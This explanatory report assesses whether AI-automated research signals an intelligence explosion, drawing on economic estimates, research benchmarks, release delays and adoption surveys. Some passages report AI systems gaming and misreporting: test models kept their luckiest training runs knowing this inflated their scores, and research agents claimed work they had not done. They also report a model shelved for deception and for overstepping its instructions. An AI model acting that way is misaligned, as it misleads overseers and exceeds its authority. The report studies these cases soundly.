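The comparison is even harder before full automation, because research labour grows both because AI is taking over more tasks and because software is improving. The pace can then rise several times in a row even if *r* is below 1, but these rises stop when AI has no more tasks to take over. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence about *r*.

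### Estimates of *r*

Since nobody has fully automated AI research, economists estimate *r* from the years when people did the research. If software improves at a steady rate while research effort grows, the extra effort must be exactly offsetting the growing difficulty. In that case, *r* is the rate of software improvement divided by the growth rate of effort.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied this model to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields extend well below 1, one of them to 0.38.

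The data are weaker than these intervals suggest. A count of language papers misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which are standard in language models but owe a lot to work on computer vision. To measure output, Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate per field, so they had to assume that software had improved steadily.

They also tried a method that doesn't rely on papers, using OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Its spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85, and they gave computing two-thirds of the weight. They put software progress at 1.1, which means roughly a tripling every year:

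$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

Chan and colleagues use a more recent estimate of software progress, a doubling every 4.5 months, which gives an *r* of about 1.6 in the same formula. So the choice of estimate is enough to move *r* from one side of the threshold to the other.

Chan and colleagues calculate what would follow from the paper-count averages, $a = 1.40$ and $b = 1.01$. Each doubling of software would multiply the growth rate by $2^{0.39} \approx 1.31$, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. Progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the jump in the workforce when automation happens.

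The value of $a$ looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, although researchers usually get in each other's way. If $a$ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

Accounting for computing power changes the estimate much more. The 17-month figure assumes that AI labour can grow without any more computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill consider a simple alternative in which labour supplies one-third of the research input and computing supplies the rest. This divides every estimate of *r* by three, putting them all below 1. With Chan and colleagues' averages, each doubling of software would then cut the pace by about 31%. So the same history implies either a tenfold speed-up within a year and a half or a feedback loop that weakens immediately, depending on how much research relies on experiments.

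### Computing power for experiments

Companies' past spending offers some evidence on whether researchers can make up for scarce computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from a period when computing became far cheaper relative to salaries. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, which is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of computing to staff when staff become 1% more expensive relative to computing. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a larger workforce can compensate for a lack of chips by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers run short of experiments to learn from.

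The first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, so an explosion looked possible. The second counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could afford, because small experiments might not reveal what works at full scale. Its estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help without also running more large experiments.

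Neither figure is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company, in every year, gave research a third as much computing as training, based on one report of how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024. A fixed ratio implies that the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is below 1, software progress cannot keep accelerating without limit unless ideas get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Progress could still speed up a great deal before reaching the limit. If labour and computing have equal weights and the elasticity is $\sigma$, unlimited AI labour speeds up research by a factor of at most $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$.

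| Elasticity | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (none) |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 32 |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, by Eth's co-author Davidson, discusses a case like the table's last row, where the limit is about 30. At that pace, a decade of software progress would take four months. Evidence that the elasticity is below 1 therefore does little by itself to distinguish an intelligence explosion from gradual diffusion, because the world would look much like the diffusion account at 0.5 but not at 0.83.

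A direct measurement would be better than another regression on spending. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. If runs a thousandth of the full size reliably show which method works best at full size, a company can try many ideas on the chips it has.

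Some methods barely help in small runs and become useful only in large ones. Past progress may therefore have depended partly on growing computing power, in which case *r* would be lower once that growth stopped. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion. He expects the effect to be small because he guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, which leaves little time for scale to change between measurements. He asks the companies to publish the data that would test this guess.

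### The time each cycle takes

The formulas so far treat improvement as continuous, with each better idea speeding up research immediately. In practice, a company has to train a new model before that model can help with the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026), Toby Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time* and argues that it matters more than earlier mathematical models allowed.

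In the continuous model, software reaches infinity by a definite date whenever *r* is above 1. Many people picture an explosion this way, though nobody expects it literally. Ord shows that growth in cycles behaves differently, because each cycle adds only a finite amount. Software can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many cycles fit in before it, so the cycles must shrink towards zero length fast enough for their total length to stay finite. If successive cycles take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total length has no limit, and there is no runaway however much each cycle adds. If they take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 of a year, and so on, they all fit into one year, and a runaway follows even if each cycle adds the same fixed amount.

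Training can't take zero time, so Ord thinks the growth rate is more likely to rise and then level off when the cycles cannot get any shorter. Suppose each cycle doubles software, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 70% as long as the last until they reach a minimum of one month. After about 18 months, software would be doubling every month, and it would continue to do so until it reached some other limit.

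That is still more than 4,000-fold a year. Ord's argument counts against the vertical curves in some models, but it gives little reassurance to anyone worried about the speed of AI progress. As he notes, if automation made everything ten times faster, with no compounding, each year would bring a decade of progress.

Eth and Davidson respond to concerns about long training runs by noting that better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient in the past, so companies could keep shortening the runs. However, a tenfold efficiency gain can either cut a training run to a tenth of its length or produce a better model in the same time, but it can't do both in full. Chan and colleagues mention that companies could also work around long runs by continuing to improve one model after its main training run. They found no direct evidence on how far either approach can go.

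Ord wants leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. The gain from each cycle matters too, because software can grow ever faster even on a fixed three-month cycle if it doubles in the first cycle, quadruples in the next and rises sixteenfold in the one after that. If a company's cycles get shorter while the gain per cycle holds steady or grows, its progress is compounding. If the gains shrink as fast as the cycles do, the company is releasing models more often but not progressing any faster.

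Even good records would leave room for doubt. Ord notes that growth over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a runaway, because growth can speed up after a slow start or slow down after a fast one. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third would be evidence of acceleration, but it would also fit a loop with a minimum cycle time.

### Working in parallel, and learning from data

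Research may also contain steps that have to happen in order, such as finishing one experiment before designing the next. The standard model has no firm limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill point out the absurd result that, with enough AI researchers, it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes.

How much this matters depends on $a$. Replacing a few thousand people with 20 million AI researchers would increase labour roughly ten-thousandfold. Research would then go 10,000 times faster if $a$ were 1, 100 times faster if it were 0.5, and about 16 times faster if it were 0.3. Companies could measure the exponent directly by giving the same research problem to 10, 100 and 1,000 agents and recording how long each group takes to reach the same result. If a hundred times as many agents finish only four times sooner, $a$ is about 0.3. This trial needs no historical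 data, but it would measure $a$ only for the problem chosen.

A shortage of data could also hold research back. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even today's rate of progress. Reinforcement learning makes models less dependent on that text, but it works best where feedback is quick and a computer can check the answers, as in much of AI research.

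Ho and Whitfill say that an explosion would look less likely if most past software progress came from better data, though they add that AI might also improve the data by filtering it or inventing new problems. A controlled experiment could train an old algorithm on new data and a new algorithm on old data, then compare both with the original pairing. If the new data alone accounted for most of the gain, the next question would be whether AI or human experts had produced that data.

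### Can AI choose the right experiments?

The loop also stalls if people must keep doing some essential part of the work. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could produce an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate, but they have no data on which tasks those will be. Research judgement is the obvious candidate, and three tests from 2026 gave very different impressions of how good AI is at it.

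The most favourable is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measures *experimental taste*, the ability to choose useful experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The model under test never writes code, which separates this ability from programming skill. It describes an experiment, and a separate AI agent, the same one for every participant, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on the chip within 120 hours of real time. The eight problems come from AI research and include choosing training data and defending models against malicious prompts.

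Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best attempt at each problem as the standard. They measured how much computing a model needs to match that standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

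But the models' final scores show no acceleration. Relative to the experts' scores, they have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. The two measures can diverge because progress on a problem slows over time. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 hours for the rest. A model whose score is always only 11% higher than the expert's reaches that final score in 20 hours, so it counts as twice as efficient.

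When Jaffe and Sherburn put their efficiency trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the probability that better research taste alone could drive an explosion rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive. It assumes that the recent trend will continue and that short problems on one chip represent research at a leading company. They chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, which probably makes AI look better. On the other hand, the models had about one-thirtieth of the experts' budget.

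### Inventing a method and answering an open question

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, run by Epoch AI, in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human technique teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had never seen it, each got 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

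Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared results after equal training time. Fable 5's method did not help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, despite reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Two newer models had probably seen the published technique during training but still failed to match it fully, so part of the difficulty was implementing a known idea, not just coming up with a new one.

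Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the target score as well. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI use and extra computing to answer each one. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for the conference.

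The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

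Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had done the work. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are known for the diffusion account, helped lead the study. These are good reasons to want a replication by people who expect an explosion. Bias probably doesn't explain the whole result, since the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance either.

A larger test outside AI research supports the same conclusion. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for following up their own work and the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 135 papers in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its records.

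### How the results fit together

These tests hold AI to different human standards.

| Test | Target score supplied? | Human standard |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Yes | Best of a few experts, each with 40 hours of chip time |
| Owen and Bye | Yes | A new technique that worked well enough to publish |
| Kirgis and colleagues | No | A paper good enough for a leading conference |

An expert with 40 hours of chip time will rarely invent a technique worth publishing. Published techniques are also the ones that succeeded, and nobody counts the human attempts that failed. Claude Opus 5.5 could therefore beat experts at short, well-scored projects and still fall far short of the best human research. Having a target score can't be the whole explanation, because Owen and Bye gave their models one and the models still failed.

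The models also differ, as Opus 5.5 is newer than any model in the other two tests except those that had probably already seen the technique. Research efficiency is doubling every few months, so a gap of one generation could matter a lot. The simplest check is to give one current model all three tests, using a technique published after its training data ends. If that model also beat the experts on short projects and failed at invention, the age of the models would no longer be a good explanation.

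Skill at short projects could speed up research considerably, especially if Anthropic is right that most progress is incremental. It also eases the shortage of computing power, because a researcher who needs half as many experiments gets twice as much out of the same chips. Jaffe and Sherburn caution that their measure applies to experiments done one after another. A larger cluster can run more experiments at once, but it doesn't give a researcher more rounds of learning from the results.

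Progress can keep compounding only if AI also finds improvements that people would not have found with more time. The models' final scores are a better measure of this than their efficiency. If those scores began to double every three months as well, or if human authors started accepting agents' answers to their own research questions, it would be much harder to argue that people must keep supplying the important ideas. False claims of success would still slow progress, since people would have to check every result. If people spent fewer hours checking and no more errors were found later, that would show this limit was easing too.

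## Does a widening gap between internal and released models signal an explosion?

The tests of research ability described above used released models. A company's newest model may be better, and its own researchers may have been using it for months. If that model speeds up research, the company has a reason to keep it to itself, so an explosion might first appear as a growing gap between the models companies have internally and the ones everyone else can use.

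### Why a company might keep its best model

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the main argument for treating a widening gap as a sign of an explosion. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable staff. A model that could do their work might give the company the equivalent of tens of millions more of them, which could be worth far more than selling access to the model. The report also expects a "winner takes all" race, in which the leader benefits from denying rivals both the model and information about it. It concludes that companies may release less and less, and may never release some of their most advanced systems.

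A company that releases a model can still use it for research, so keeping the model private helps the company only if a release would put it at a disadvantage. Chips that serve customers cannot run experiments at the same time, and rivals who buy access can speed up their own research or train their models on the released model's answers. The incentive to withhold is therefore strongest when chips are scarce and rivals are close behind, as is the case now.

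Toner and colleagues reason similarly and list the gap among their indicators. They mark it as especially feasible to collect, but not as especially valuable.

### Delay and capability gap

People use the word "gap" for two different quantities. The *release delay* is the time from a model's first use inside the company to its public release. The *capability gap* is the difference, on a given date, between the scores of the best internal model and the best released one. If a company improved its models steadily and released each one unchanged after the same delay, then

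$$\text{capability gap} = \text{pace of improvement} \times \text{release delay}$$

If progress speeds up, the capability gap can grow while the delay stays the same. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) quotes one of Anthropic's fits to its index, in which scores rose by 15.5 points a year before late 2025 and by 28.8 points a year afterwards. An 8-point gap equals about 6 months of progress at the old pace ($8/15.5 \approx 0.52$ years) and about 3 months at the new one ($8/28.8 \approx 0.28$ years).

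| Pace of improvement | Gap with a 3-month delay | Gap with a 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 points a year | 4 points | 8 points |
| 28.8 points a year | 7 points | 14 points |
| 155 points a year (imaginary) | 39 points | 78 points |

The last row shows how easily an explosion could stay hidden. On Epoch AI's similar index, GPT-5.5 scores 32 points higher than the first GPT-4, which OpenAI released three years earlier. If progress were ten times faster than the old pace, a three-month delay for routine testing would hide a bigger advance than that, even at a company that wanted to release everything.

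A wider capability gap may just be another effect of acceleration, in which case counting both would count the same evidence twice. A longer delay between building a model and releasing it would be new evidence, because faster progress doesn't lengthen that delay.

There is little sign that delays between internal use and public release are getting longer. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023, according to Stix and colleagues, and it held back its voice-copying model, Voice Engine, for more than a year. OpenAI can't have been hoarding an automated researcher in either case, because no model could do that job in 2022. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Fable 5, the first model of that class for general use, came out 15 weeks later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general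 use* (2026).

At about 10 points a year, roughly the pace before 2024, GPT-4's six-month delay equals a capability gap of 5 points. At 28.8 points a year, the 15-week delay equals a gap of 8 points. The comparison is rough because the first pace is from Epoch AI's index and the second from Anthropic's, and two models are too few to establish a trend. But the delay seems to have shrunk while the capability gap grew.

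### Problems with measuring either one

Outsiders can calculate a model's delay only after its release, so the average leaves out models that are never released and looks too short. Outside testing offers a partial check. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects public statements about when external evaluators got access, and notes that OpenAI began recruiting experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before launch. But many companies don't publish such dates, and the testers may have had a different version from the one later released.

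When a company widens access in stages, it is also unclear when the delay ends. Selected partners got Mythos Preview six weeks after Anthropic's staff did, so its delay was 6 or 15 weeks, depending on whether partner access counts as release. Other companies' models raise the same problem. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that no publicly released model came late to those markets in the first five months of 2026, but that several models went only to selected organisations. Someone counting only public releases would conclude that delays had disappeared.

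The capability gap fluctuates from week to week. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the model was about 8 points ahead of Opus 4.6, judging by eye from Anthropic's chart. Nine days later Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which returned to the old trend and so was probably about 3 points ahead of Opus 4.6. That reduced the gap to about 5 points, even though Anthropic was still holding back the same model. The average gap over a year would be more informative than the gap on a single day.

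Internal and released models can score the same on a general index and still differ in particular skills. Fable 5 has safeguards that stop ordinary users from using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biology, while approved users of its sister model, Mythos 5, face fewer restrictions. Stix and colleagues write that companies experiment internally with "helpful-only" models, which never refuse a request.

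### The public record

Companies rarely say when they start using a model internally, so most of the evidence comes from models they have publicly delayed, restricted or cancelled.

| Model | What the company did | Reason it gave | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model | Postponed it a second time, July 2025 | More safety tests | Release on 5 August 2025 |
| OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model | Kept it internal, July 2025 | Experimental model with techniques meant for later ones | OpenAI released GPT-5, a different model, in August 2025 |
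| Claude Mythos Preview | Gave it only to selected partners, 7 April 2026 | Large jump in capabilities, with a risk of misuse for hacking | Fable 5 for general use, 9 June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Slowed its development and release, August 2026 | Possible "critical" hacking ability | Staged release from 3 September 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled its release, 28 September 2026 | Deception and exceeding its instructions | Research continues on the same base model |
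| Models behind mathematical results | Used them internally, October to December 2026 | None known | Unclear |

The first case shows that a company can delay a model that is no more capable than one already available. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company needed time to test high-risk areas, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. When the delayed model came out, it scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, lower than the 147.3 scored by OpenAI's o3, which anyone could already use.

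### Safety holds

A company could cite safety while quietly keeping a model for its own research. If the danger comes partly from the model's own behaviour, a company sincere about safety should restrict its internal use too.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. A model with this ability could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company had also put its largest planned run on hold, and much of its work with Astra was waiting for more secure systems. It said the security work had greatly delayed its research.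 New monitoring was using about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing the model six days later. Seetharaman reported for Reuters that internal tests showed Astra to be significantly more capable than any OpenAI model the public could use, so there was a real capability gap for a few weeks. But OpenAI had slowed its own research, which a company trying to exploit that gap would not have done.

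The Mythos case is more ambiguous. Anthropic said in the model's system card that it had limited the model to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity because of the large increase in capabilities, although its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. Anthropic's own staff used the model widely, often with more freedom and less supervision than they had given earlier models. Stix and colleagues predicted this pattern, but it also makes sense if the main worry is criminals outside the company.

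Two facts make hoarding less likely. *The Compute Confession* (Pouladian, 2026) lists Google and Microsoft among the partners. Both develop AI themselves, so they are odd companies to trust with a secret research advantage, even if Anthropic limited them to defensive work. Anthropic also released Fable 5 only about two months later.

GPT-6.1 Astra had faults that would matter in research as well as in a product. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on tests of staying within its authority and reporting its own actions. A research agent that misreports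 what it did wastes its users' time, so OpenAI had less to gain from keeping this model than its ability would suggest.

Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes GPT-6.1 Astra as an expected major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Before cancelling it, OpenAI had planned to sell it in October, a month or so after GPT-6 Astra came out, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping its best models for internal use. OpenAI's research may still benefit from the cancelled model, though. Davis (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI will keep using the same base model, meaning the model before the later stages of training.

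### Chips, serving costs and unfinished research

Pouladian thinks hardware, not safety, was the main reason for restricting Mythos. He calculates that Anthropic could not afford to run the model for everyone. Miraflow quotes Anthropic describing it as "very expensive to serve". But high cost alone would normally lead to a high price, not a refusal to sell. A shortage of chips is a better explanation, since a company may not want to take on customers it cannot serve.

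The release of Fable 5 doesn't show which reason mattered more. Anthropic had added safeguards by then, but in those two months it may also have found more computing capacity or made the model cheaper to run.

A shortage of chips is also compatible with an explosion. A company with too few chips has to choose between its customers and its researchers. If it turned away paying customers so that AI agents could run more experiments, it would be making the choice Stix and colleagues predict. To recognise this, outsiders would need to know both when the company releases its models and how it divides its computing power.

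In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which only about 10% of the human contestants reached. The company did not expect to release a model with that mathematical ability for several months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*. The best explanation for the delay is that the model was unfinished. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog inferred that GPT-5 might be significantly behind what OpenAI had internally. That was a fair inference about mathematics, but a model can be excellent at contest proofs and still be a poor research assistant. Laboratories have always had experimental models ahead of their products, and they would have them during either an intelligence explosion or gradual diffusion.

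The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are harder to interpret. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, refuted two standard assumptions in computer science. Vassilevska Williams credited the original proof to an internal Anthropic model. In December, an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, and GeekRadar reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

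These models clearly had exceptional mathematical ability, but the results aren't enough to measure either gap. Estimating the capability gap would require giving the best released model the same problems and computing budget. Estimating the delay would require outsiders to know which later product, if any, came from each model. The same difficulty arose in July, when OpenAI was testing what MacRumors (2026) calls a "more capable pre-release model" that was not Astra.

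### The pressure to release

Companies also have commercial reasons not to delay releases. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and investors want to see revenue. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes the Astra release as part of an effort to regain the initiative, and OpenAI said the model surpassed Anthropic's best. OpenAI released two more GPT-6 models within the month.

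Cheaper competitors add to the pressure. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. If Anthropic sold only an old model, some customers could switch.

If a company voluntarily withholds a model for a long time despite this pressure, that is a stronger sign of an explosion. A company would give up billions in sales from a working, safe model only if it expected something more valuable from using it internally.

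### The pattern that would point to an explosion

The possible reasons for withholding a model lead to different predictions about how the company uses it and when the hold ends.

| Reason for withholding | The company's own use | What ends the hold |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Restricted, if the model's own behaviour is the danger | Safeguards that pass tests |
| Too few chips | Depends on how the company divides them | More capacity, or a smaller version |
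| High serving cost | Limited to valuable tasks | Lower costs, or customers willing to pay |
| Unfinished research | Mostly experiments | A product that uses the same techniques |
| Keeping a research lead | Heavy and growing | Rivals catching up, if anything |

Only the last reason would lead a company to withhold a finished model after its safeguards had passed and it had enough chips to serve customers, while its own researchers used the model more and more. Delays that grew from one model to the next, leaving customers two or three generations behind, would be even stronger evidence. A large share of the company's chips would also have to be running the withheld model on AI research, because otherwise the company would be keeping the model secret without getting the benefit.

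Even this pattern would show only that the company *expected* a decisive research advantage, and it could be wrong. Some companies also withhold models as a matter of policy. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, says its one product will be a safe superintelligence, so Stix and colleagues expect it to keep all its earlier models private. The lack of releases would therefore not show whether its research was speeding up or stuck.

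No model in the public record fits the full pattern. Mythos came closest for a time, because its developer used it heavily, but models of its class reached the public within four months. The mathematical models might fit, but too little is known about them. The record so far is therefore about equally likely under an explosion and under gradual diffusion.

The absence of the pattern isn't very reassuring either, because an explosion doesn't require secrecy. A company might release good models throughout an explosion to pay for more chips, and even its ordinary testing period would leave its internal models far ahead of the ones its customers use. If companies regularly published the dates when they first used each model internally, it would help outsiders notice this.

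### The lag of open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model, because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers the model learns in training. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is much easier to track, since researchers can test both. Epoch AI earlier estimated the average lag at 3 months, or about 7 points on its index. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of 4 months and 8 points. A change this small could easily be noise, because the uncertainty range for a single model's score is often about 10 points wide.

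This lag measures how quickly one group of developers catches up with another's released models. It depends partly on access to chips and on how much developers can learn from a rival's published outputs. It doesn't measure the leading companies' unreleased models, and it could even shrink during a hidden explosion.

Suppose the best released closed model scores 158 and the best open one scores 150. The closed developers then stop releasing improvements, while their internal models rise to 180 and open models reach 156. The lag that outsiders see shrinks from 8 points to 2, although open models are now 24 points behind the best internal models. Toner and colleagues worry about this hidden gap when they warn that automated research could leave open-weight models further behind. Policies that assume the two groups are close would fail, and nobody could tell from the published lag.

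The lag is more useful for testing a company's stated reasons. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trail closed ones by 6 to 7 months in hacking ability, longer than on the general index. By October 2026, GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A company that holds back a model because of its hacking ability therefore gives defenders perhaps half a year. If it kept the model private long after people could download an equally dangerous one, the risk of hacking would no longer explain the decision, and a wish to keep a research lead would become a more plausible reason.

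## Do revenue and adoption that lag capability point to diffusion?

The number of people who use laboratories' released models, and the amount they pay, look modest next to the benchmark scores. Gradual diffusion predicts this lag, but an explosion hidden in a laboratory's best internal models, which outsiders can't see, would also produce it at first. The lag therefore can't distinguish the two early on, although people who expect diffusion often treat it as evidence for their view.

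### Why general-purpose technologies pay off late

Electricity is the standard example of a widely useful technology that took decades to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David described the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened a generating station in New York in 1882, yet in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not supply half of it until around 1920.

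A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Early adopters of electricity often replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. This usually required a new factory, and owners had little reason to abandon an old one that still made money. Engineers also had to learn how to design the new factories. David attributes about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of electric motors.

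*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models this pattern. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology must also invest in new processes, training and data. National statistics mostly miss these investments because they are intangible. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year, and it assigns 10 of them to spend two years redesigning its work around AI.

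| | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Year 3, if the redesign raises output by 20% | 100 | 0 | 1.2 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by a third, forming the J-curve. True productivity never fell, because the redesign was also output, and part of the later rise is a return on two years of investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that if such investments related to computers are counted, US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level.

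Weak productivity figures in AI's early years therefore do not show that AI is useless. They do not show that a boom is coming either, since a technology that never pays off also costs money at first.

### What the adoption surveys count

Estimates of the share of businesses or people that have adopted AI range from about a sixth to more than half, mostly because the surveys ask different questions.

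| Source | What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Firms that use AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same survey, weighted by employment | The same, but large firms count for more | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | People who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Gallup | Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | Third quarter of 2026 | 53% |
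| Gallup | Employees who use AI at work daily | Third quarter of 2026 | 16% |
| McKinsey | Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | Published August 2026 | 37% |

The first two rows come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. If the 18% of firms that use AI employ 32% of workers, they have on average about 2.1 times as many staff as firms that don't. The third row comes from Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The Gallup figures come from *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), and the McKinsey figures come from *The state of AI in 2026*.

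The Census Bureau's figure has risen since. It was between 17% and 20% from December to early May, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By December 2026 it had reached a quarter overall and more than 60% among computing and publishing firms, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

The jump between these figures and those from before November 2025 is partly due to a change in the survey question. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the Census Bureau used to ask whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function. A bakery that uses a chatbot only for its accounts would have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Even with consistent wording, the same change can look fast as a percentage and slow in percentage points. Allen reports that adoption grew by 68%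 in the year to September 2025, before the question changed. If the share ended that year near 10%, it rose by only about four percentage points.

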